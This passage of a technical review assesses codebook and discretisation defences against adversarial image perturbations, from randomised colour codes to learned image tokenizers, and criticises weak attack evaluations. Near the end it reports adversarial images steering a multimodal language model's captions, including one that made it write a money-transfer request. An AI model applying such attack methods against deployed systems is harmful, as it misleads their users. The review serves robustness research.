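4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest code and classify the result.

The output is random, so a clean image x and an attacked image x′ each produce a whole distribution of discretised images. If the two distributions are nearly the same, no classifier can treat them very differently. Zhang and Liang measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become easier to tell apart. They prove that it is at most

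sqε²/(2τ²) + Σᵢ (largest divergence the attacker can cause at pixel i),

where s is the number of sampled pixels and q the number of colour channels. The first term covers the attacker's influence on the codes, and the second the influence on the lookups. Now let the classifier's margin be the probability that it gives the right class on the noisy clean image, minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. If the divergence is below half the square of this margin, the right class is still the most frequent answer on x′. Running the defence many times and taking a vote then gives the right answer with high probability. The share of test images that meet the condition is the certified accuracy, and it holds against every attack within the budget.

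This guarantee comes from the noise. When τ is zero, the first term is infinite. When σ is zero, the lookup is deterministic, so one flipped pixel makes the two outputs perfectly distinguishable and the divergence infinite. Noise alone gives a finite bound of nqε²/(2σ²) for n pixels. Adding the codebook can only tighten this bound, because processing two noisy images in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. On ImageNet, the codebook cut the bound to about a third.

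Noise alone is nowhere near enough to certify a photograph at ε = 1. On the scale from 0 to 255, with σ = 32 and an image of 299 × 299 pixels, the bound is about 131, but it has to be below 0.5 because the margin can't exceed 1. At ε = 0.1 the noise gives 1.31, and a third of that is 0.44, which just passes. Zhang and Liang found that the certificates on ImageNet were informative only below ε = 0.1, a tenth of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store.

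They measured much higher accuracy, and they used an adaptive attack. The attack ran ten steps of PGD through RandMix, a version of the defence that replaces the lookup with a soft relaxation, and averaged 100 random gradients at each step. The table gives accuracies in per cent on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Budget | No defence | Rounding colours to 2 bits | Gaussian noise only | RandDisc | RandMix |
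|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 16.0 | 20.4 | 57.3 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| 2/255 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 29.9 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| 4/255 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 29.4 | 28.3 |

At the smallest perturbation budget, all of the robustness came from the noise. At 4/255, adding discretisation more than doubled the accuracy under attack that noise achieved alone. Without noise, accuracy under attack was very low. The gain from the codebook probably isn't all gradient masking, because RandMix is differentiable and scored about as well as RandDisc. But the attack ran for only ten steps, so these scores are loose upper bounds on robustness. The defence also reduced accuracy on clean images from 97.1% to 88.6%.

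The codes have to come from the image itself. When Zhang and Liang used eight fixed colours instead, RandMix's accuracy at 2/255 fell from 48.8% to 33.6%.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) found that noise increased the distortion attacks needed but did not stop them. It attacked 100 ImageNet images, using BPDA and averaging over the randomness. Confident adversarial images needed an ℓ2 distortion below 0.02 against deterministic defences, including colour rounding. They needed more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the setting, against randomised defences, including a randomised version of the rounding.

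### From pixels to patches

Dong and Mao (2023), in *Adversarial Defenses via Vector Quantization*, extended RandDisc from single pixels to patches, reasoning that patches have more structure to exploit. Their first variant, patched RandDisc (pRD), cuts the image into separate squares of s × s pixels, adds noise to each and runs k-means to get k codes. It then adds fresh noise to each patch and replaces the patch with its nearest code.

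The second variant, sliding-window RandDisc (swRD), moves the window one pixel at a time, so most pixels belong to s² overlapping patches. It matches each patch to its nearest code, then sets each pixel to a weighted average of the values those codes give it. The weight of a patch p with code p̂ is proportional to exp(−β‖p − p̂‖²), so patches closer to their codes have more influence.

Dong and Mao compared both with RandDisc and with MART, a form of adversarial training. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent, under 20 steps of PGD:

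| Defence | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandDisc, 10 colours | 82.64 | 40.68 | 19.77 | 3.54 |
| pRD, 2 × 2 patches, 10 codes | 62.84 | 56.65 | 52.82 | 45.29 |
| swRD, 4 × 4 patches, 25 codes | 77.57 | 71.16 | 68.04 | 62.04 |
| MART | 83.07 | 65.39 | 57.57 | 32.19 |

The 2023 text doesn't establish that these numbers are sound, though they would put a filter in front of an ordinary classifier 10 points ahead of adversarial training at 8/255 and 30 points ahead at 16/255. It describes plain PGD, which follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, but doesn't explain how the gradient gets through the clustering or the lookup, or whether the attack averages over the noise. swRD lost only 6 points when the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, which is a typical symptom of a stuck attack.

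In a revised version, Dong and Mao acknowledge that the defences obfuscate gradients, and report that both remain effective under straight-through and EOT attacks. These attacks are a better test, but a straight-through gradient ignores where the codes are, and here the attacker can also move the codes by changing the patches being clustered. An attack that uses a soft relaxation of both the clustering and the quantisation, like the one Zhang and Liang used on their own defence, would be a much more convincing test.

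The guarantee doesn't make up for this. It also comes from Zhang and Liang's theorem, so it depends on the noise, and Dong and Mao used far less noise, with a standard deviation of 4 for budgets up to 16, compared with 32 for budgets up to 4. The bound for noise alone grows with the square of ε/σ, so at the largest budgets it is about a thousand times looser per pixel value.

Dong and Mao estimate the divergence numerically and argue that this gives higher certified accuracy than RandDisc's at large budgets. They sample the codes 10,000 times for a clean image and for one attacked copy of it, and fit a mixture of Gaussians to each set. But a certificate has to cover every image within the budget, and this estimate covers only the copy that their attack found. They also note that the values are highly sensitive to the number of Gaussians, and they report no certified accuracy as such.

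Patch codebooks don't need noise. In *SymDNN*, Dey, Dasgupta and Chakrabarti (2022) replaced patches with the centres of clusters fitted to clean images, and reported 42% accuracy at 4/255 and 23% at 8/255 under white-box BPDA. They argue that the transformation is hard for attackers to approximate because it comes from very large data sets. That argument depends on the attacker's gradients being poor, and image quilting, which also substituted clean patches, failed against an attack with better gradients.

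### Rebuilding the image with a learned compressor

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), the most careful recent study of this kind of defence, tests neural image compressors placed in front of an unmodified ImageNet classifier. Each compressor encodes the image, quantises the encoding and decodes it, and the classifier receives the rebuilt image. These compressors don't look up codes in a learned codebook, but they resemble a VQ-GAN with its decoder attached.

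Compressors can be judged on distortion and realism. Distortion is the average difference between each image and its rebuilt version. Realism is how closely the rebuilt images, as a population, match the distribution of natural ones. A compressor trained only for low distortion tends to blur tree leaves, whereas a realistic one generates plausible leaves. CRDR has a setting that changes the realism within a single network, so different levels of realism can be compared without switching networks. HiFiC serves as the realistic counterpart of an older compressor called Hyperprior.

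The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy at 4/255 after ten attack steps. Depending on the attack, the gradient comes from the classifier alone, the real compressor, the identity function in place of the compressor, or a network trained to imitate the compressor.

| Compressor | Clean | Classifier only | Real gradients | Identity | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior (low realism) | 78.73 | 48.76 | 78.84 | 10.94 | 0.98 |
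| HiFiC (high realism) | 61.53 | 59.52 | 11.83 | 44.65 | 24.04 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 44.92 | 16.30 | 39.36 | 28.96 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 59.80 | 35.88 | 56.36 | 47.62 |

Hyperprior looks nearly invulnerable when attacked using only its real gradients, but an attack using the imitation network reduces its score to 1%. Replacing Hyperprior's gradient with random noise made almost no difference to the score, so the gradient was useless to the attacker. For the other three, attacks using the real gradients are the strongest in the table and attacks using the identity function are weak, as Prescott and colleagues found with audio codecs.

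High realism helped in each pair, and also in every comparison with a ViT-B/16 classifier, where CRDR kept 28.28% at high realism and 14.44% at low realism. But the scores depend heavily on the length of the attack. With PGD through the real compressor at 4/255, on 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell as follows:

| PGD steps | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High realism | 36.10 | 23.30 | 20.84 | 19.94 | 19.22 |
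| Low realism | 16.24 | 9.38 | 8.24 | 7.70 | 7.68 |

The advantage of high realism shrinks from about 20 points to 11.5. Part of the remaining advantage comes from accuracy on clean images, which is 62% at high realism and only 46% at low realism. But the classifier also keeps a larger share of its correct answers under attack, 31% at high realism and 17% at low realism.

Räber and colleagues offer two reasons why compressors that produce realistic images might help a classifier. Realistic images stay close to what the classifier saw in training, which explains the better clean accuracy, and the detail the decoder invents may also cover up the adversarial noise. However, these compressors are deterministic, so the attacker can compute exactly which detail the decoder will invent and how it changes with the input. Räber and colleagues also suggest that perfect realism would be an ideal defence,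 since it would project every input back onto natural images. The break of Defense-GAN counts against that, because an image can look perfectly natural and still be misclassified.

Räber and colleagues conclude that gradient masking doesn't explain the effect. With a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 400 attack steps, high-realism CRDR keeps only 1.30% accuracy, so the attack works when it has enough room. The loss also varies no more erratically around an image at high realism than at low realism. These are fair arguments against the total masking seen in Hyperprior. But the loss surface is about six times rougher with either version of CRDR than with the bare classifier, and an attack that succeeds at a large budget may still miss the worst image at a small one. Räber and colleagues also used only one loss function for the PGD runs and didn't repeat them with different random seeds.

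This is better evidence that the optimisation is difficult than that the defence is robust. The 19% accuracy at 4/255 is an upper bound, and it is less than a third of what the best adversarially trained ImageNet models keep. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of 11 of the top models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, and it lowered the accuracy of every one.

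## Codebook layers added to a network as a defence

Other groups have put a learned codebook into a network, or directly in front of one, and reported that the network resists attacks. To judge whether the codebook causes this resistance, we need to know what else they trained, how the attack handled the lookup, and how the same network performs without the codebook.

### DEFEAT: a codebook on CLIP's features

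CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, trained on about 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar vectors. To classify a photograph, it encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and picks the class whose sentence vector is most similar to the image vector.

Adversarial training of the whole model takes a lot of computation. Adversarial prompt tuning takes less because it leaves the image and text encoders frozen. It replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few learned vectors and trains only those on attacked images. Two such methods are APT, which learns prompts for the text encoder, and FAP, which learns them for both encoders. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack* that these methods still depend on continuous image features, which an attack can shift. Their method, DEFEAT,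 adds a codebook.

Papernotes' *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, a third-party summary of the paper, describes the design and the results in detail. An image goes through these steps:

1. CLIP's frozen image encoder, a ViT with 32 × 32 patches, produces a class feature, which is one vector for the whole image, and one vector for each patch. A 224 × 224 image has 49 patches.
2. A VQ-VAE encodes each patch vector, replaces it with the nearest code, and decodes the result.
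3. A learned weight for each patch combines the rebuilt vectors into a single image vector.
4. The model compares this vector with the text vectors to get one set of class probabilities, and compares the ordinary class feature with them to get another. The prediction is the average of the two.

Chen, Wei and colleagues quantise the patch vectors because a single code for the class feature would lose too much information, and an error in that code would change the description of the whole image.

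Training updates the prompt vectors, the VQ-VAE and the patch weights, using only images attacked with three PGD steps. The loss has four parts: the classification error, the VQ-VAE's own loss, a penalty that keeps the rebuilt image vector close to the class feature, and a penalty that keeps the learned prompts close to the handwritten ones.

The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over 11 of the 15 datasets, after training on 16 images per class. The attack is 100 steps of PGD at 4/255.

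| Method | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with handwritten prompts | 33.67 | 10.79 |
| APT | 51.08 | 20.26 |
| FAP | 50.50 | 19.82 |
| DEFEAT | 50.98 | 36.05 |

DEFEAT matches the other two methods on clean images and beats them by about 16 points under attack.

### How much of the gain comes from the codebook

Some of the robustness that Chen, Wei and colleagues report comes from their image encoder, which uses weights from TeCoA, an earlier project that fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images. The 10.79% in the first row of the table comes from this adversarial training alone, without a codebook or learned prompts.

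Another of their tests isolates the codebook better. The continuous features scored 19.44% on clean images and 11.21% under attack. Rebuilding the patch features through the VQ-VAE raised the score under attack by 1.7 points, to 12.90%, and lowered the clean score by 1.5 points, to 17.90%. The gain under attack is much smaller than the 16-point gain from the table, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the data and the training may differ.

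The rest of DEFEAT's lead might come from the penalty on the prompts, which Chen, Wei and colleagues say improves robustness by itself. ADAPT, a later method with the same first author, uses the same penalty, and Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested ADAPT without it in *Learning What Not to Learn*. On the classes used in training, accuracy under attack was 27.37% without the penalty and 27.48% with it. The penalty helped more on classes the model hadn't seen, where accuracy under attack rose from 12.54% to 15.65%. DEFEAT's table covers classes seen in training, so the penalty probably explains little of its lead.

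The new module is a more likely source. APT and FAP train only prompts, whereas DEFEAT also trains a VQ-VAE and a projection on attacked images, so adversarial training can adjust far more parameters. The results with more data fit this explanation. With 100 training images per class instead of 16, DEFEAT's accuracy on attacked ImageNet images rose from 19.06% to 22.71%, while APT and FAP barely improved.

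The obvious control would be the same module without the lookup, which is an ordinary autoencoder on the patch features, trained on the same attacked images. Papernotes describes comparisons between quantising patches, class features and pixels, but no such control. Without one, we can't tell whether the codebook blocks perturbations or the extra network has learned to correct them.

Another reason for doubt is that none of the training objective's four parts compares a clean image with its attacked copy, so nothing directly rewards giving both the same codes. The VQ-VAE learns to rebuild the features of attacked images as they are. Chen, Wei and colleagues plot a much smaller gap between clean and attacked features after the VQ-VAE, but a VQ-VAE that pulled the features of all images closer together would also shrink that gap, along with the gaps between classes.

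### The way round through the continuous features

Half of DEFEAT's prediction comes from the ordinary continuous class feature, which never passes through the codebook. Suppose the codebook half gives the right class a probability of 0.70 and one wrong class 0.20. If an attacker pushes the continuous half to 0.05 and 0.90, the averages are 0.375 for the right class and 0.55 for the wrong one, so the model is wrong even if no token changes. This works whenever the continuous half favours a wrong class over the right one by more than the codebook half favours the right class over that wrong one.

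Chen, Wei and colleagues keep the continuous half because the codebook half alone is less accurate on clean images. Mao, Jiang and colleagues made a similar trade-off by giving their ViT a pixel embedding alongside its tokens. *Vector Quantization With Self Attention for Quality Independent Representation Learning* (2023) also describes a codebook layer whose output is combined with the original features, but the layer is meant to handle corrupted images, not attacks.

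The continuous half also makes gradient masking harder to notice. PGD could be attacking only the continuous half, as with the ViT's pixel embedding. Accuracy would still fall, so the usual signs of a stuck attack wouldn't appear.

The attack's loss may matter too. Cross-entropy depends only on the right class's probability. Suppose the codebook half gives the right class 0.50 and spreads the rest thinly over many classes. If an attack cuts the continuous half's probability for the right class to zero but splits it evenly among three wrong classes, the averages are 0.25 for the right class and about 0.17 for each of the three. The prediction is still correct, and further changes to the continuous half can raise the cross-entropy by almost nothing. An attack using a loss based on the gap between the right class and the most probable wrong one would concentrate the continuous half's probability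 on a single wrong class and change the prediction.

For models without a codebook, PGD gives a fairly good estimate of robustness to stronger attacks. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues ran both PGD and AutoAttack at 4/255 on several prompt-tuning methods, using classes that the models hadn't seen in training. APT's accuracy was 9.83% under PGD and 8.56% under AutoAttack, and FAP's was 14.98% and 12.19%. DEFEAT would keep most of its lead if it lost only as much, but there is no reason to expect so small a loss from a model with a codebook lookup. PGD is the only attack that Papernotes reports for DEFEAT, and it lists adaptive attacks designed for the quantiser as an open question.

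There is some evidence that the attack can get through a codebook lookup. Chen, Wei and colleagues also tried a VQ-VAE that rebuilds the image's pixels before they reach CLIP, and it scored 9.26% on clean images and 0% under attack. Their VQ-VAE is trained with straight-through gradients, which PGD may well have used. However, a straight-through gradient is a better stand-in when the output closely resembles the input, and a codebook trained on 16 images per class may not rebuild CLIP's features very faithfully.

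Chen, Zhuang and colleagues compare ADAPT with TeCoA, APT and FAP, and call FAP the previous state of the art, although DEFEAT's reported lead over FAP was 16 points. They may have left out DEFEAT because they compared only methods that tune prompts. DEFEAT still needs to be tested against attacks on each half separately, attacks on both halves together that use a soft relaxation of the lookup, and attacks that use a loss other than cross-entropy.

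### A codebook for each input in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An attacker can alter what the agent observes without changing the world, for example by adding noise to a robot's camera. *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives each number in the observation its own small codebook, with 4 to 16 codes in most experiments. The agent trains on the quantised observations from the start. Because the codebooks apply to the raw input, no encoder can amplify a perturbation before the lookup.

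The tests used simulated robots and three kinds of ℓ∞ perturbation: random noise, changes that alter the agent's actions as much as possible, and changes that lead to the actions with the lowest estimated reward. The last two use ten steps of PGD. The table gives the average robustness score, which is the agent's reward, on a scale from 0 to 100, over a range of attack strengths.

| Task | No defence | Even rounding | Codebooks | Robust training | Robust training and codebooks |
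|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 55.7 | 60.4 | 68.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 |
| Hopper | 46.1 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 73.5 | 75.3 |
| Ant | 44.8 | 44.7 | 53.2 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| Reacher | 96.5 | 97.3 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 98.8 |
| Pendulum | 72.5 | 89.6 | 95.3 | 83.6 | 85.8 |

The comparison includes the same agent without a codebook, which makes it more informative than DEFEAT's. Codebooks added 11 points on average to the undefended agent. They added less to an agent that already had robust training, and codebooks alone did much worse than robust training on Hopper and Ant.

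Luu and colleagues give two reasons why codebooks should help. One is that a smaller codebook reduces the number of codes an attacker can reach, which is true but doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. Suppose a value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the codes are evenly spaced, and an attacker can raise the value by up to 0.02. The attack succeeds only if the value lies within 0.02 below a border between codes.

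- With 4 codes, there are 3 borders, so the attack succeeds for 6% of values and raises the output by 0.25.
- With 16 codes, there are 15 borders, so it succeeds for 30% of values and raises the output by 0.0625.

The average rise is 0.015 with 4 codes and about 0.019 with 16, compared with 0.02 without a codebook. Fewer codes make a successful change rarer but larger, so the attacker loses little on average. Learned codebooks can do better if the values cluster, because the borders between codes then fall where there are few values. That may be why learned codebooks beat evenly spaced rounding by about 5 points in the robot tasks.

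Their theorem has the same weakness. It assumes that the agent's policy is Lipschitz, and shows that an attack can reduce the reward by at most a constant times the largest distance between a quantised clean observation and its quantised attacked version. This maximum covers all possible states, including those right beside a border, so it is at least the full gap between two codes. Shrinking the codebook widens that gap and loosens the bound. In their experiments smaller codebooks were usually more robust, and 32 codes gave little protection, but those results cover only the states the agents visited.

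Their other reason is that quantisation isn't differentiable, which they say makes a defence harder to circumvent. They describe the straight-through estimator as part of this advantage, although it is also the simplest way for an attacker to pass gradients through the lookup. They don't explain how the gradient passed through the codebooks in their PGD attacks.

Codebooks also raised scores under random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients, from 71.5 to 78.5 on Ant and from 84.4 to 88.9 on Walker2d. The gain was much larger under the Walker2d attack on the agent's actions, where the score rose from 42.1 to 65.4. This pattern could come from a real defence or from an attack with a poor gradient, and ten steps of PGD aren't enough to tell which.

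Luu and colleagues also tested two Atari games with 4 codes for each pixel. In Freeway, a budget of 3/255 cut the undefended agent's reward from 33.9 to 0, while the agent with codebooks still earned 32.9. Rounding to evenly spaced values earned 32.7. Simple game graphics, like MNIST's digits, suit a small codebook because they have large flat areas in a few shades. In Pong, the protection ended abruptly, and the agent with codebooks scored −20.3 at 10/255, close to the lowest possible score of −21.

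### Radio links and radio signals

*Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a system for sending images over a radio link. The transmitter and receiver share a codebook, so the transmitter sends only code indices. Hu and colleagues argue that the codebook keeps the features that matter for the task and drops imperceptible details, including adversarial ones.

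The system has three other defences. Adversarial training perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs, a mask hides the parts of the image where perturbations are most common, and an extra module suppresses features that have little to do with the task. Hu and colleagues report that the complete system is significantly more robust against an iterative version of FGSM. Adversarial training should improve robustness even without a codebook, so this result provides very little evidence about the effect of the lookup.

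They also consider an attacker who adds one fixed perturbation to the received radio signal without knowing the images or the state of the channel. The codebook could make this attack more harmful. Codes with neighbouring indices needn't be similar, so a receiver that misreads an index may look up a code that is nothing like the intended one.

A more direct comparison comes from Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*. Their classifiers identify which of six methods a transmitter used to encode data in a radio wave. They tested a codebook in two places:

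- A VQ-VAE rebuilds the signal before an ordinary classifier reads it. It turns 1,024 complex-valued samples into 64 tokens from a codebook of 128 codes, which makes the signal about 146 times smaller. The training objective rewards faithful reconstruction.
- A second model has the codebook inside the classifier, between the encoder and the classification head. Its training objective rewards correct classification.

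Both objectives include a penalty from information bottleneck theory that limits how much information the tokens carry about the input. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 on normalised signals, PGD cut the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 100% to about 33%. The classifier with a built-in codebook scored 99.47% on clean signals and about 90% under attack. With the VQ-VAE in front, the ordinary classifier's accuracy stayed above 95% for small and medium perturbations. With a continuous autoencoder in the same position, its accuracy was only 54% under PGD at 0.1.

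The comparison with the continuous autoencoder, a kind of control that DEFEAT lacks, suggests that the codebook lookup itself removes perturbations that a similar network without a lookup lets through. It is harder to attribute any gain in robustness to the built-in codebook, because its classifier also had a different training objective from the ordinary classifier.

Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic call their attacks white-box, but for the VQ-VAE the attack appears to be white-box only with respect to the classifier. Their formula takes the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the attacked signal then passes through the VQ-VAE. The built-in codebook is part of the model under attack, but they don't say how the gradient passes through it. Their lookup also picks codes at random, with a probability that falls with each code's squared distance from the embedding, so a strong attack would average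 over many draws. Training already uses a smooth approximation of this random choice, which an attacker could reuse.

They also counted how many codes appeared in the tokens only after an attack, relative to the variation between two random draws for the same signal. The built-in codebook's tokens changed less than the VQ-VAE's, but the VQ-VAE preserved accuracy slightly better, so a low rate of token changes is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy. The task is also easy, with six signal types and hardly any background noise. Its classes are far enough apart for a coarse codebook to work, which may not be true of photographs.

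### Attackers who do not know about the codebook

An attacker who doesn't know about a codebook uses the whole perturbation budget to raise the loss of the network without it. Some embeddings may still cross into another cell, but only by accident, and the lookup erases every shift that stays inside a cell. The radio VQ-VAE was tested against this kind of attacker, with good results. The image compressor HiFiC and the neural audio codecs also did well against attacks designed without them in mind.

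Many real attackers don't know which codebook a model uses. Hu and colleagues describe one who downloads a set of images, adds perturbations and uploads it again for others to use. Such an attacker can't know which models will read the images. Luu and colleagues' codebook added only about 5% to training time, so an operator could train a private codebook for each system and replace it regularly. This is a reasonable defence for an operator who mainly faces perturbations copied from elsewhere, even if it would fail against an expert with full access.

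The benefit on photographs may be smaller than these examples suggest. Mao, Chen and colleagues kept a VQ-GAN at test time, but it recovered only 5 to 6 points on DamageNet's ready-made adversarial images, leaving most of the damage in place.

Secrecy is also hard to keep. Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic consider only white-box attacks because so many models are now openly available, and the code for both DEFEAT and the reinforcement learning defence is public. An attacker who only suspects that a model has a codebook can train a substitute model that has its own codebook and use it to craft attacks. Neither the radio study nor the reinforcement learning study includes this test, which would show how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing the particular codes and how much disappears once the attacker knows there is a codebook.

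## Attacks on discrete image tokenizers, and training them to resist

Many recent vision models use a public tokenizer, so an attacker can know the codebook. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked three public tokenizers with full knowledge of their weights, then trained two of them to resist and attacked those again. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether discreteness protects a transformer that reads images. Their models have no continuous path around the codebook, unlike DEFEAT or the ViT with a pixel embedding, so an attack can succeed only by changing tokens.

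### Three tokenizers and the models built on them

TiTok turns a 256 × 256 image into 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 codes, for a total of 1,664 bits. Its encoder is a ViT trained to rebuild ImageNet images. Unlike a VQ-GAN's tokens, TiTok's have no spatial layout, so an attacker can use every pixel to move any one of the 128 embeddings. FlexTok also produces a sequence with no spatial layout, and the user can choose its length to balance compression against the quality of the rebuilt image.

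UniTok uses a larger ViT with 16 × 16 patches and is trained on 1.28 billion captioned images, both to reconstruct each image and to match it to its caption, as CLIP does. Its quantiser has eight codebooks, each with 4,096 eight-dimensional codes. Each patch becomes eight tokens, so an image takes 24,576 bits, about 15 times as many as with TiTok.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked larger models that contain these tokenizers. *FuseLIP* (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) puts a frozen TiTok in front of a single transformer that reads images and text together. The transformer receives the indices of the 128 image tokens, followed by the text tokens, and looks up a learned vector for each. It returns one embedding for the whole input, so it can classify photographs the way CLIP does, without training on the classes (zero-shot classification). FuseLIP comes in small (FuseLIP-S) and base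 (FuseLIP-B) versions.

FuseLIP can also handle a photograph and a text query together. In two retrieval tasks, OI-Crop and OI-Pos, the model gets both and has to pick the right crop from a pool. All the crops in OI-Pos come from the same photograph, while OI-Crop adds crops of the target object from other photographs.

UniTok can classify images zero-shot on its own because a small extra module maps its codes into the same space as text embeddings. It is also the image encoder of UniTok-MLLM, which passes the tokens to the language model LLaMA-2-7B to answer questions and write captions.

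### An attack without labels

Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attack on the pre-quantisation embeddings solves

max Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where hᵢ(x) is the embedding at position i for image x. APGD climbs this objective for 100 steps. At the clean image the sum is zero, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is zero too and the search has to start from a random point nearby. After that, each step pushes every embedding further in the direction in which it has already moved.

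The attack uses only the encoder, so it takes little compute against a system like UniTok-MLLM, whose language model has far more parameters than the tokenizer. The same perturbed image can also degrade the output of every model that uses the tokenizer.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried four versions, which differ in whether they measure distances before or after the lookup. The table gives FuseLIP's accuracy in per cent on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

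| Distance the attack maximises | FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | FuseLIP-B, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed embedding to clean embedding | 70.7 | 37.8 | 70.5 | 37.6 |
| Perturbed embedding to clean code | 70.6 | 39.7 | 71.1 | 42.1 |
| Perturbed code to clean embedding | 76.3 | 50.5 | 78.6 | 46.9 |
| Perturbed code to clean code | 76.1 | 50.2 | 77.2 | 49.0 |

The two versions that use the perturbed code are clearly weaker. Their loss stays the same until a token flips, which misleads APGD when it sets its step size and picks the best image so far. The direction of the gradient also changes, because the gradient of a distance depends on its end points and these versions replace the perturbed embedding with its code. Bhagwatkar and colleagues therefore aren't quite right to attribute the difference to the loss values on the grounds that the straight-through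 gradient is the same in all four cases.

### Tokenizers without a defence

To measure the worst case, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also used the correct answers to attack whole models. They ran AutoAttack on the classifiers and 100 steps of APGD on the retrieval tasks, with straight-through gradients for the codebook lookup.

UniTok's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.3% to 0.0% at a budget of 2/255. FuseLIP-B's accuracy on Imagenette fell from 93.6% to 2.6% (13 of the 500 test images), and at 4/255 it was zero. On OI-Crop and OI-Pos it fell from about 70% to 7.4% and 5.4%. One would expect roughly the same results from an ordinary network with no defence.

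The result casts further doubt on SeiT's near-perfect score at 8/255, because FuseLIP has the same design and lost nearly all its accuracy at a quarter of that budget. The tokenizers differ, though, so this doesn't measure SeiT's robustness. The models with 1,664-bit and 24,576-bit bottlenecks both collapsed, so the size of the bottleneck made no visible difference.

The strength of the label-free attack depends on the model. On UniTok, it was about as strong as AutoAttack, leaving 0.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 7.1% on Imagenette at a perturbation size of 2/255. On FuseLIP-B, it left 70.5% accuracy on Imagenette at the same perturbation size, while AutoAttack left 2.6%.

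The number of changed tokens helps explain the gap. At 2/255, the label-free attack changed about 123 of the 128 tokens in images that fooled FuseLIP-B, and about 118 in images that the model still classified correctly. At 4/255, the counts were 127 and 126. FuseLIP-S was a little more stable at 2/255, with an average of 77 changed tokens in images it still classified correctly, but that average rose to 125 at 4/255.

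These numbers are the clearest evidence that small perturbations can change discrete tokens. Most embeddings moved into another cell under a perturbation too small for a person to see. But the model often withstood having nearly all its tokens replaced, presumably because most of the new codes represented similar content and the label-free attack finds harmful changes only by chance.

Of the tokenizers' reconstructions of the attacked images, TiTok's were the most distorted, while the subjects in FlexTok's stayed recognisable. The attack still hurt classifiers built on these two tokenizers to a similar degree.

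An attacker can also steer the tokens towards a chosen image. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved a picture's embeddings towards those of a panda photograph, UniTok-MLLM captioned the picture as a panda. An attack through the whole model made UniTok-MLLM write a request to transfer money.

### Fine-tuning the encoder

The defence trains the tokenizer against the label-free attack. Let h with the superscript "orig" be the embeddings of the original tokenizer, which stays fixed, and h those of a copy under training. The training minimises

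max Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢᵒʳⁱᵍ(x)‖², over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

averaged over the training images. For each image, ten APGD steps find a harmful δ, and the update then pulls the perturbed embeddings back to where the original tokenizer put the clean ones. Only the encoder changes. The codebook, the decoder and any model that reads the tokens stay as they were, so the new encoder can replace the old one directly. Fine-tuning took one epoch, a single pass over ImageNet, and used no labels.

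This training leaves the codes where they are and reduces how much the encoder amplifies a perturbation, which ordinary tokenizer training does not limit. The lookup tolerates small shifts, so a perturbed embedding can get its old code without returning exactly to its old position.

The table gives accuracies in per cent for different training budgets. The FuseLIP-B columns average Imagenette, OI-Crop, OI-Pos and Caltech101 (photographs of about a hundred kinds of object). The attacks are AutoAttack and, for retrieval, APGD.

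| Training budget | FuseLIP-B, clean | FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | UniTok ImageNet, clean | UniTok ImageNet, 2/255 | UniTok ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 77.3 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 74.6 | 52.1 | 27.0 | 66.9 | 31.9 | 10.5 |
| 8/255 | 72.2 | 55.2 | 38.3 | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| 12/255 | 68.1 | 55.3 | 40.0 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 25.6 |
| 16/255 | 63.5 | 52.6 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 32.1 | 23.6 |

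These are large gains for a change to one component that takes little compute, but on ImageNet the larger gains come with a substantial loss of clean accuracy. When trained at 4/255, UniTok loses almost no clean accuracy but reaches only 10.5% accuracy under attack at the same budget. Training at 12/255, three times the test budget, raises accuracy under attack to 25.6% but lowers clean accuracy by 17 points. The training attack doesn't directly try to make the classifier err, so it probably needs a much larger budget to produce changes as harmful as AutoAttack's.

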